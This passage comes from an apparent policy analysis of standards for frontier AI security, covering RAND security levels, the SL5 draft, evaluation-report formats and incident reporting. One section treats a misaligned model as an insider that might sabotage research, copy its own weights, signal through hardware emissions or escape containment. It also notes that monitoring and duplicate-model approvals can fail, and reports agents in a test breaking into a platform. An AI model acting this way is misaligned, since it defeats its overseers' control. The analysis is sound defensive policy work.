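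The other assessments have similar boundaries. A SOC 2 report covers the system that management describes, and can leave out the controls of a supplier such as a cloud provider. A FedRAMP authorization covers a particular cloud service, and may not include the cluster that trained the model behind it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* recommend that an assessment focus on the components, processes and data for which the provider is responsible. That is a sensible way to divide work between companies, but an attacker can target whichever company has the weakest defences.

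RAND gives two examples of attackers using such gaps. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in old media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. In 2022, hackers reached Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through an outside vendor with access to its systems.

A standard for weights could reduce this problem by setting the scope itself. RAND names five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on large trained models, the company's internal use, the public API, and copies that another organization runs on its own premises. The standard could require a certificate to cover every setting that holds a full copy of the weights, or to name the ones it excludes. Without that information, a buyer or regulator can't tell whether a certificate covers the weights.

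### The state of official work

NIST's control overlays would be a natural way to set the missing values, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains an overlay can do. "Security controls for AI developers" is one of the five use cases in the project, now called COSIS. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) lists the developer overlay as the third of four and plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. However, NIST describes this overlay as a mapping of existing controls to SP 800-218A and to draft guidance on misuse, "resources pending". Such a mapping would help developers find the right controls, but it might not set any new values.

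NIST's schedule has already slipped. It first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first drafts to April–June 2026. That outline is still the latest document linked from the NIST project page, which was last updated on 20 October 2026.

The outline covers predictive AI. Its two examples are a system that forecasts when machinery needs maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Two of the outline's choices would be poorly suited to protecting frontier model weights if NIST carried them over to the developer overlay.

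One is the assumption that the organization has already put the moderate-impact baseline in place. Under US federal rules, moderate impact means that a security failure could have a serious adverse effect, and high impact means a severe or catastrophic one. Frontier developers' own policies discuss catastrophic harm, so the high category seems to fit their most dangerous models better. According to NIST, the moderate baseline also lacks the control against exfiltration, though it includes least privilege. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

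The outline does add the exfiltration control, but only for deployment and maintenance, on the grounds that losing data may matter less during development and training. That may well be true for a résumé screener, but a frontier developer holds its newest weights for weeks or months before release, often before anyone has finished testing what the model can do.

Other official texts are broader still. A preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which describes outcomes and leaves each organization to set its own requirements. As RAND points out, this flexibility is reasonable when the organization bears most of the loss, but harder to justify when its security affects everyone else. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes a voluntary UK code with baseline provisions for many types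 of AI system. The UK government wants to turn the code into a global standard through the European standards body ETSI. A baseline for ordinary AI products will probably be closer to SL1 or SL2 than to the upper levels.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) is more directly relevant, since its security commitments apply to the most capable models. It requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop, rather than setting a numbered level. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, and must account for its models' current and likely future capabilities. An appendix lists security measures, but a signatory may replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

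Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office how their measures meet the goal, and how far those measures align with international standards or other guidance. The *Code of Practice* gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance but does not require any of its levels. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore choose goals that correspond to different RAND levels, and the AI Office would have to judge whether each was adequate. The commitment also does not apply to any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

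### Is this the ripest area?

Several things besides the age of existing standards suggest that model-weight security is ready for formal standards. RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and they disagreed about SL3 on details, such as whether it should be slightly stricter or include a few more measures. Auditors already know how to check logins, access lists and network settings, and most of these controls stay useful as models improve. A committee could start from existing controls, require that the scope include every full copy of the weights, and specify the details those controls leave open where experts agree.

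There was less agreement about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures are enough against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A committee certifying protection against those states today would have to take a side in that dispute. Some of the necessary technology is also missing, and work on a separate SL5 standard is meant to fill that gap.

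Sceptics also object that no public evidence shows which level any frontier developer meets, even at the lower levels. A company that names an attacker in its policy is only stating an aim. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others with a reason to see them, and a certificate does not give a RAND level. RAND reports a general understanding among many of its experts that many organizations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels, but this is much weaker evidence than an assessor's finding about a named company.

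This objection has some force, because it is hard to confirm that developers have converged on the same practice if nobody outside can see what they do. There is also no public evidence that a developer with every SL3 measure in place would stop the criminal groups that SL3 is meant to stop. RAND bases the levels on expert judgement and records of past attacks, and describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

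But evidence is lacking partly because companies have no common measure to report against. They also have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret. A standard would let an independent assessor examine those details and report the result to a regulator without making them public. It seems worth writing one now for SL1, SL2 and the less disputed parts of SL3. Committees would learn from the first assessments which clauses auditors interpret differently. Mistakes in most clauses would be easy to correct, provided that nobody presents a pass at these levels as protection against a determined state.

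## Where do security requirements for frontier AI go beyond existing standards?

Ordinary security standards fall short when the attacker is a highly capable state, or when the threat comes from the AI model itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre that only trains frontier models, and found several gaps. Companies usually inspect the traffic entering and leaving a network, but a training cluster moves most of its data between its own chips, often too fast for the usual monitoring tools. The standards also give too little guidance on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Outside classified settings, they rarely require enough protection against spying on a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The foundation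 recommends adding overlays to a strong existing baseline.

### The SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Its six authors work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025 and consulted about 100 specialists from frontier developers, government and data centre companies. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. Despite its title, version 0.1 is a preliminary draft that no recognized standards body has approved.

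The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of published research. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation and use a state's infrastructure. The main intended user is a developer close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer's best models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, which gives rival states a reason to steal or sabotage them. The draft therefore calls for protecting research secrets as well as weights, along with a model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which could help someone copy it.

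The 43 controls come from ten families in SP 800-53. For each one, the draft reprints NIST's text and adds guidance. In many cases, it also specifies details that NIST leaves to each organization.

| Control family | Controls | Example of what the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Outside data stays in a separate staging area until it passes screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs next to the weights |
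| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Interlocking double doors at every entrance |
| Program management | 1 | Monitoring of staff increases with their access |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five sensitivity levels, with new checks every 13 to 18 months |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Shielded racks for machines that process protected models |
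| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tests on a sample of AI chips before the company accepts them |
| System and communications protection | 11 | A hardware limit on data leaving the weights' network |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed |

For ten of the 43, all in acquisition and supply chain, the guidance is mostly for companies to apply an existing NIST publication on supply chain risk. Most departures from current practice involve the network, the chips and the buildings.

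### Weight enclaves

The SL5 network has an air gap, so it has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites, including secure offices in a city. It contains smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves, which hold the protected weights and the machines that need to read them, for instance to train a model or study its internal workings.

A researcher who wants to change a training run would write the code elsewhere on the SL5 network, because the draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave. The company would then test and cryptographically sign the code, and the enclave's chips would run only signed code. Results would leave the enclave through a connection whose hardware limits the speed.

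This connection must be limited to about 0.25 megabits per second for the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take at least two years. That is enough for text, but sites that train a model together have to exchange updates that can be about as large as the model's weights. Without heavy compression, one such exchange would also take about two years. The draft therefore requires larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues admit may make training across several sites infeasible.

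The limit is set at the enclave's boundary, so it applies to the whole group of machines rather than to each one. The draft doesn't specify a number and leaves each company to choose one based on its model size and the attackers it expects.

Limiting the speed of outgoing data also does little to protect research secrets, because a 20-kilobyte file of code would pass through the same connection in less than a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats compartmentalization, in which each person knows only part of the work, as the main protection for such secrets. Compartmentalization could slow research more than a speed limit does, because researchers could no longer discuss ideas freely.

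### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers what a company could not prepare in those six months.

Its rules for buildings draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier. The rules allow windows only where a safety code requires them, and ban wireless devices inside. Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking out. Adding all this to a finished data centre would be slow and expensive.

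AI chips have to protect data from the computer that hosts them and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to stop physical attacks. Customers have to request such features before the manufacturer finalizes the design. The AI company also needs time to build a staff vetting programme before it can give anyone access under the new rules.

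RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53 and estimates that implementing them would take six to twelve months. A developer could therefore wait until fairly shortly before it needed SL3 to start work, but would have to start earlier for SL5.

Developers are also still far from the higher security levels. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave her personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some seemed much less secure. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a later commentary, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3.

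### Questions that the authors leave open

The draft requires staff with the most sensitive access to pass a private version of the US government's background check, based on sources a company may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether this is enough to stop a state from placing a spy, or whether government has to take part. Ordinary government clearances would create other problems. Thiergart called the process too slow for the industry, and said non-US citizens make up a very large share of its technical staff and fill positions where nobody could replace them.

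It is also unclear whether anyone can reliably detect adversarial content, such as training data that plants a hidden behaviour in a model. The draft requires companies to screen all outside data for such content, although it acknowledges that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. An assessor could check that a company screens its data, but not that the screening would stop the attackers the draft is meant to guard against.

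It is also unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance connections from attack by a state. If it can, a later version of the draft might allow direct links between enclaves, and a company that had put all its computing in one place to comply would have done so unnecessarily. An appendix lists further questions, such as whether a company's own security chief should certify its buildings, as the draft allows.

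A company that met all 43 controls in the draft would still not reach SL5, because the draft leaves out most of the ordinary measures SL5 depends on. The planned complete version builds on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Department of Defense's level for cloud services that handle secret information. IL6 combines FedRAMP High with rules for national security systems and classified information, according to *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned online list of controls. Version 0.1 leaves a detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5 to a later revision, so assessors do not yet have a complete list to check against.

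NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), analyses threats to the computing environment. It leaves the building, site, supply chain and staff to a related project, so it does not settle the questions that take longest to act on.

### The model as an insider

An insider threat usually means an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. A model that writes code, runs experiments or reviews security settings has this kind of access too. If it is misaligned, or an attacker has tampered with it, it might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to another machine. Thiergart and colleagues name this threat but do not yet propose measures specific to it.

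Existing controls on insider threats are designed for people. NIST's guidance for SP 800-53 suggests looking for warning signs such as disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with co-workers, partly through personnel records. A model has no employment history to check, and a confidentiality agreement does not deter it. Requiring two approvals also works less well if both come from copies of the same model, because the copies probably have the same flaws.

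Many technical controls against human attackers also work against the model itself. A limit on outgoing data works the same whether a spy or the model starts the transfer, and a rule that chips run only signed code applies equally to both. The draft's shielding rules also account for the possibility that an advanced model could send signals by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

A standard that treats models as insiders would have to specify what each running copy may read and change, which actions need a human's approval, and who can withdraw a model's access. It would also have to give each copy its own identity in the logs. These requirements look fairly easy to check, but we lack evidence on whether they work, especially on how often human reviewers and automated monitors catch a capable model that is trying to hide what it does. Thiergart listed the effectiveness of monitoring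 and containment among the open research problems. She also argued that containment could delay a superintelligent system's escape but not prevent it indefinitely. A certificate should therefore state which models the assessors tested and expire when a more capable one arrives.

### Containing agents during tests

Containment matters most during some safety tests. To find out whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) can carry out a cyberattack, testers may switch off its safeguards and encourage it to attack. In July 2026, two OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in an internal test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

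SP 800-53 does contain a control for opening suspicious files in an isolated environment. It gives little help with an agent that needs tools, works for hours and can look for weaknesses in its surroundings. The SL5 draft says that experiments run by models belong in "confined" environments outside the weight enclaves, but doesn't specify how strong the confinement must be. A standard for test environments would have to cover at least the following:

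| Subject | Possible requirement | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Block everything except listed services | Whether an agent can use a listed service to reach others |
| Passwords and keys | None that work outside the test | How reliably a company can find stray ones |
| Strength of isolation | Separate hardware above a stated level of cyber ability | How well test scores predict the ability to escape |
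| Monitoring and shutdown | Logs and a stop control that the agent cannot reach | How quickly operators notice and stop an escape |
| Trial before use | Human experts and an agent try to get out | How many failed attempts justify confidence |

Tighter containment can make a test less informative. Testers cannot see what an agent would do with real websites if it has no internet access, and a simulated internet may leave out the weakness that matters. A standard could let testers open a connection if they recorded the reason and added monitoring. The requirements on passwords, logs and shutdown could probably go into a standard soon, because they take little effort to meet and are easy to correct. Certifying that an environment can hold a given model would be premature until testers have published many more escape attempts, including successful ones.

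### Writing requirements before anyone has built the system

The best argument for codifying SL5 early is that waiting for proof could leave too little time to build it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present path, developers will likely automate AI research before they reach SL5. If a chip feature takes three years to design and manufacture, a developer that asks for it only when its models become dangerous will receive it three years too late. Several customers asking for the same feature also have more influence over a manufacturer than one does. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme for similar reasons.

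Early preparation would not immediately slow research. A company could order better chips and build a suitable site now, then wait until it activates SL5 to require signed code and two-person access. It would still pay for construction, and some of that money would be wasted if the requirements changed.

Once SL5 is active, however, it could greatly hinder research, because researchers could no longer test small changes interactively on a protected model. This would affect safety work too, since studying a model's internal workings requires direct access to the weights. The air gap also rules out serving outside customers from the same network. A company under competitive pressure may therefore build the site but never activate the rules.

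Some evidence suggests that parts of the design are feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models, although fixed software and limited connectivity would restrict their use. Training is harder to secure because researchers keep changing the software. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team is building prototypes of SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

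Even when a written requirement has a test suite, passing it may not show much about real equipment. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a specification from the security company OPAQUE that releases the key to encrypted weights only after the receiving hardware proves that it meets agreed conditions. The specification's public test suite runs 91 checks on made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the AI chip. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on real hardware, but passing the suite shows only that the program's logic works. The system also cannot recognize an attacker who has extracted a valid key from a chip. The SL5 draft relies on the same kind of proof from its chips.

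Government contracts could also make the SL5 draft binding before anyone has tested it or answered its open questions. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal article on Mondaq, notes that several NIST security publications have ended up in procurement rules.

Developers and chipmakers should probably use the SL5 draft now as a shared specification for design and purchasing. The building rules and several of the encryption requirements have a long history of government use, and the requests to chipmakers cannot wait for a finished standard. Certification should wait until the mapping from IL6 exists and an elite team has attacked a working prototype that has real chips and staff. Otherwise, a developer could rely on a premature certificate and train a model that a foreign state would spend $1 billion to steal, in a facility that nobody had seriously tried to break into.

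## Are evaluation reports and model documentation ready for a common format?

A standard for model reports can set the format, meaning what a developer must tell readers about each test. The developer can still choose the method, including which questions the model gets and what score should cause alarm. For example, a virology test may require the model to give one correct answer this year and every correct answer next year, and a field called "type of answer" can record both.

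### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes the most detailed format so far for reporting dangerous-capability tests. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", but no standards body has adopted the format. More than 20 outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and frontier developers commented on the drafts. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks (sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring), not uplift trials or red-teaming.

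| Category | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, what a given score would show, a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, how graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
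| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum and a full-credit level. To earn half a point on one of them, a report must state whether the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must also include all or most of the following: the score ranges that would count as such evidence, a justification for those ranges, and whether the developer chose them before or after running the test.

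Few of the criteria require a developer to run anything new. A report without a human baseline can still earn full credit if it explains why one was infeasible or uninformative and offers another way to interpret the score. Only what appears in the report counts, so the developer has to repeat any human scores that a benchmark's designers published in their own paper.

Some of these facts could help an attacker, so a developer may black out, for example, the name of a pathogen in a sample question. It can also give sensitive details to an independent organization, such as a government AI security institute, and print that organization's statement about them in the report. STREAM then counts the item as reported. Readers have to trust the organization's judgement, but they know that somebody outside the company has seen the material.

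### How three reports from 2025 compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because these were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. The reports predate STREAM, so none of the companies had tried to meet it. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three researchers settled the disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They let the companies comment on the results.

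Reed and colleagues scored each criterion by the best treatment it received in any report, for any test. On that generous measure, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven, even in part. None printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

The reports did much worse on the criteria for individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

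STREAM has 28 criteria, but the comparison counts 23, probably because some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply when people grade the answers, and another three when a model does. Three apply when there is a human baseline, and two when there is none. At most 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria can therefore apply to one test. A multiple-choice test needs no graders, which removes three more. The possible totals are 23, 22, 20 and 19, the same totals that appear in the comparison.

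McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all 28 STREAM criteria, but no single test can satisfy them all. A committee turning STREAM into a formal standard would have to specify which criteria apply to which kind of test.

The comparison is also weak evidence that independent assessors would agree. All three of its authors helped write STREAM, and they could not avoid some subjective judgement. Before STREAM was published, five people used a late draft to score two model reports, and its authors then clarified the wording. A committee could repeat that exercise with assessors who did not help draft it.

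STREAM still seems to be at version 1, and nobody seems to have published a similar check of 2026 model reports. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but three reports from one spring can't establish a trend.

### What one missing line can hide

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and later used it to test o3 and the older o1.

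| Version of the test | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Pick every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may no longer distinguish between strong models.

OpenAI did state that it had used the single-answer version, and it could not have flagged a departure from SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only afterwards. But OpenAI did not explain in the report that this version was easier and might hide an improvement. It included such an explanation for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The virology comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

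The nine-point difference could easily be chance if the test had only 100 questions, because the usual rough margin of error for the gap between two models would be about 13 points either way. With 400 questions, the margin would be about 7 points. STREAM therefore also requires reports to state the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty.

Reed and colleagues ran into a similar problem. To show why human baselines help, they added experts' scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version than Gemini had. A caption discloses this mismatch. Without it, readers would have overestimated Gemini's performance relative to the experts.

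### Results that a program can read

A person can compare three PDF reports by hand, but not thousands of results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record for benchmark results in JSON, a text format that programs can read. In one of its examples, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one place and 48.8 in another on the same general knowledge test because the software that ran the test differed.

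Their record has five parts: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and optionally the model's individual answers. It also states how to interpret each score, because 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language but poor as the share of coding problems solved. Contributors may leave fields blank, so old results with missing settings can still be included. Converters translate the output of three widely used testing programs, so people don't have to retype it. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, rerunning even the cheaper tests in the database could cost up to $370,000, so making existing results reusable could save money.

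*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines this database's results with information about the benchmarks. It warns readers about missing settings, thin documentation, results from a single source and scores that are not comparable. It is separate from *EvalCards* (2025), an earlier proposal for reports that are easy to write, read and find.

Ghosh and colleagues examined about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

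They also found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the project looks for, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields, but this probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. The project had a matching documentation record for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had no such record, and the figure partly measures how much the project had collected. The same caution applies to the settings, since a database that takes a developer's score from a table may miss a setting mentioned elsewhere in the document.

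These machine-readable records would suit part of a safety report. They can hold a score, a model version or a limit on answer length, and a program can check whether an entry is present. But explaining why a score below 60% should reduce concern about a novice misusing a virus takes a paragraph of text. A standard could require machine-readable records for the numbers and settings, and STREAM-style text for the threat and the conclusions.

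### Who gets to see what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a report by reader:

| Reader | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general method, models tested, main results, limitations |
| Trusted networks of governments, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, how testers enhanced the model |
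| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies or others who need it | Exploitable weaknesses, training data, private question sets |

These tiers agree with STREAM on several points. Both favour publishing a sample question with the dangerous parts removed, which none of the three 2025 reports did. They conflict over elicitation. STREAM requires public detail on prompts, tools and computing limits unless it is sensitive, while the Forum reserves most of that detail for trusted networks. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish more, but they did not reach a consensus. As a compromise, the Forum suggests developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation or the general techniques they used.

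For many items, the tier can depend on the results. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is understandable, but a reader who sees a blank field can't tell whether the developer never ran the test, ran it and found nothing, or found something alarming. Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, since the public then has to rely on the quality of the test.

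*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of government AI institutes, takes a similar approach with three audiences. At minimum, evaluators should report the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system they tested, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. The guidance favours withholding a large share of each question set, because later models may train on published questions and make the test useless.

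The EU Code of Practice also gives different readers different information. Its Model Documentation Form mostly covers how a company made and distributes a model, with details such as architecture, training data and energy use. It marks which items are for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. For the most capable models, signatories send the AI Office a separate report on severe risks and how they tested for them. They publish a summary only where the public needs it to assess or reduce those risks.

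A standard could accommodate all these approaches if it required one of four entries in every field: the information itself, the name of the outside body that received it, "not done", or "not applicable". Developers would use the same entries whatever the result, so readers could tell withheld information from an accidental omission. The standard would not have to settle the dispute over elicitation details, and later editions could change which audience receives each item.

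### A complete report of a poor test

The most serious objection to a common format is that it could make bad tests look credible. Suppose a developer writes 20 easy multiple-choice questions about biology, gives them to its model with a basic prompt, and fully describes the questions, the prompt, the scores and their uncertainty. The report could satisfy every applicable STREAM criterion while giving almost no information about whether the model could help build a weapon. A busy official might notice only the perfect score and miss a problem that a biologist would see.

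McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because a report can comply even if its tests are "highly flawed". A committee could reinforce that warning by leaving out a total score and letting assessors certify only that a report is complete. Evaluation Cards already omits grades and pass marks.

A report with every field filled in can also mislead by omission. STREAM applies only to the tests a developer chooses to report, so no field would be empty if the developer left out its most worrying test or never tested for a danger at all. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers eight developers, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biological risks and did not cover chemical ones. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring developers to list every test they planned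 or ran, and the risks they did not test for.

A common format makes it easier to compare a developer's figures with somebody else's, although it cannot stop a developer from entering false numbers, as Volkswagen did with its emissions data. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports that METR produced in partnership with developers, including ones on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If outside evaluators and developers filled in the same fields, a reader could see whether different scores came from different settings.

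Nobody has shown that better reports lead to safer models, so the case for a standard depends partly on how little work it takes to follow. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough to meet many criteria, and their template is three pages long.

A first edition could therefore require the facts readers need about almost any test: the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number and type of questions, the scoring, the tools, the results with their uncertainty, a point of comparison, and the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Forecasts and descriptions of what would overturn the conclusions are less ready because developers would have to make new judgements as well as report existing ones. It makes sense to only recommend these until more companies have tried them. ISED warns that rigid templates encourage gaming, which is another reason to keep the compulsory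 part short.

Reports on AI agent tests need extra fields soon, including one for the limits that testers set. An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers stopped it after an hour, and the score is the same in both cases. In the data behind Evaluation Cards, no agent result had an entry for these limits.

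## Is incident reporting ready for a common standard?

Unlike a model report, which describes tests that a developer planned, an incident report describes something that went wrong. Authorities may need it within days, before the developer understands the cause. A standard would have to specify which events count, how to grade their severity, who reports to whom and by when, which facts to include, who may read the reports, and what the developer must do afterwards. It would also have to cover near misses, in which harm could have happened but did not.

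*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a voluntary framework for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (*Recital 115*), and the Code of Practice adds deadlines. California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, or SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025), also sets incident reporting rules. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has similar rules in *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), which take effect on 1 January 2027.

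| Part | OECD framework | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Listed harms, or events that could plausibly lead to them | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds major cyber breaches | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | Same as California |
| Near misses | Included as "hazards" | May trigger a review of the developer's own framework | Only if the model deceives its developer in a dangerous way | Same as California |
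| Severity | Five grades, from hazard to disaster | No grades, but the type of harm sets the deadline | No grades, but imminent danger shortens the deadline | Same as California |
| Recipient | Each country decides | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First report | No deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule |
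| Fields | 29, of which 7 are compulsory | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, corrective action, root cause | 4 | Same 4 |
| Confidentiality | Left to national law | Officials must protect confidential information | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Similar exemption; yearly summary from 2028 |
| Follow-up | Optional field for action taken | Updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Developer may amend its report | Same, but the office may add requirements |

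### Fields and deadlines

California and New York agree on the incident-report fields because New York copied California. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor proposed replacing her state's bill with California's text almost word for word, and legislators then negotiated some stricter terms. The agreement between the two states is therefore weak evidence that these are the right fields.

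Both states require reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. Neither requires the model's name or the date the developer discovered the incident. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so an official with only the required information could not tell whether a report was on time.

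The OECD form has a similar gap. The date and the name of the AI system are optional, perhaps because members of the public can use the form and may not know them. The seven compulsory fields are a title, a description, the system's connection to the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Perset and colleagues began with 88 criteria from four sources, including a product recall portal and databases of AI incidents. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others. This method finds what databases usually record, which may differ from what an investigator needs.

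These gaps are easy to fix because a developer can state which model version was running, what tools and permissions it had, when the event began, and when staff noticed and reported it. An assessor can check the answers against the company's logs, and the questions would hardly change as models improve. The EU requirements, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), already cover most of these details.

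Legislators will probably continue to choose different deadlines, but a committee could still standardize the sequence of a short first notice, updates and a final report. Under the EU Code, the first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final report is due 60 days after the incident is "resolved". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) considers an incident resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so a slow company can postpone its final report for as long as it keeps sending updates. A standard could limit how long the final report can be delayed.

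If the fields and stages matched, a developer could send the same core record to every authority. A shared format would also remain useful if federal rules replaced the state ones. Both states allow their agencies to accept a federal reporting scheme that is substantially equivalent or stricter. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes one proposal in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the Trump administration may also challenge the state laws.

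### Three cases from 2026

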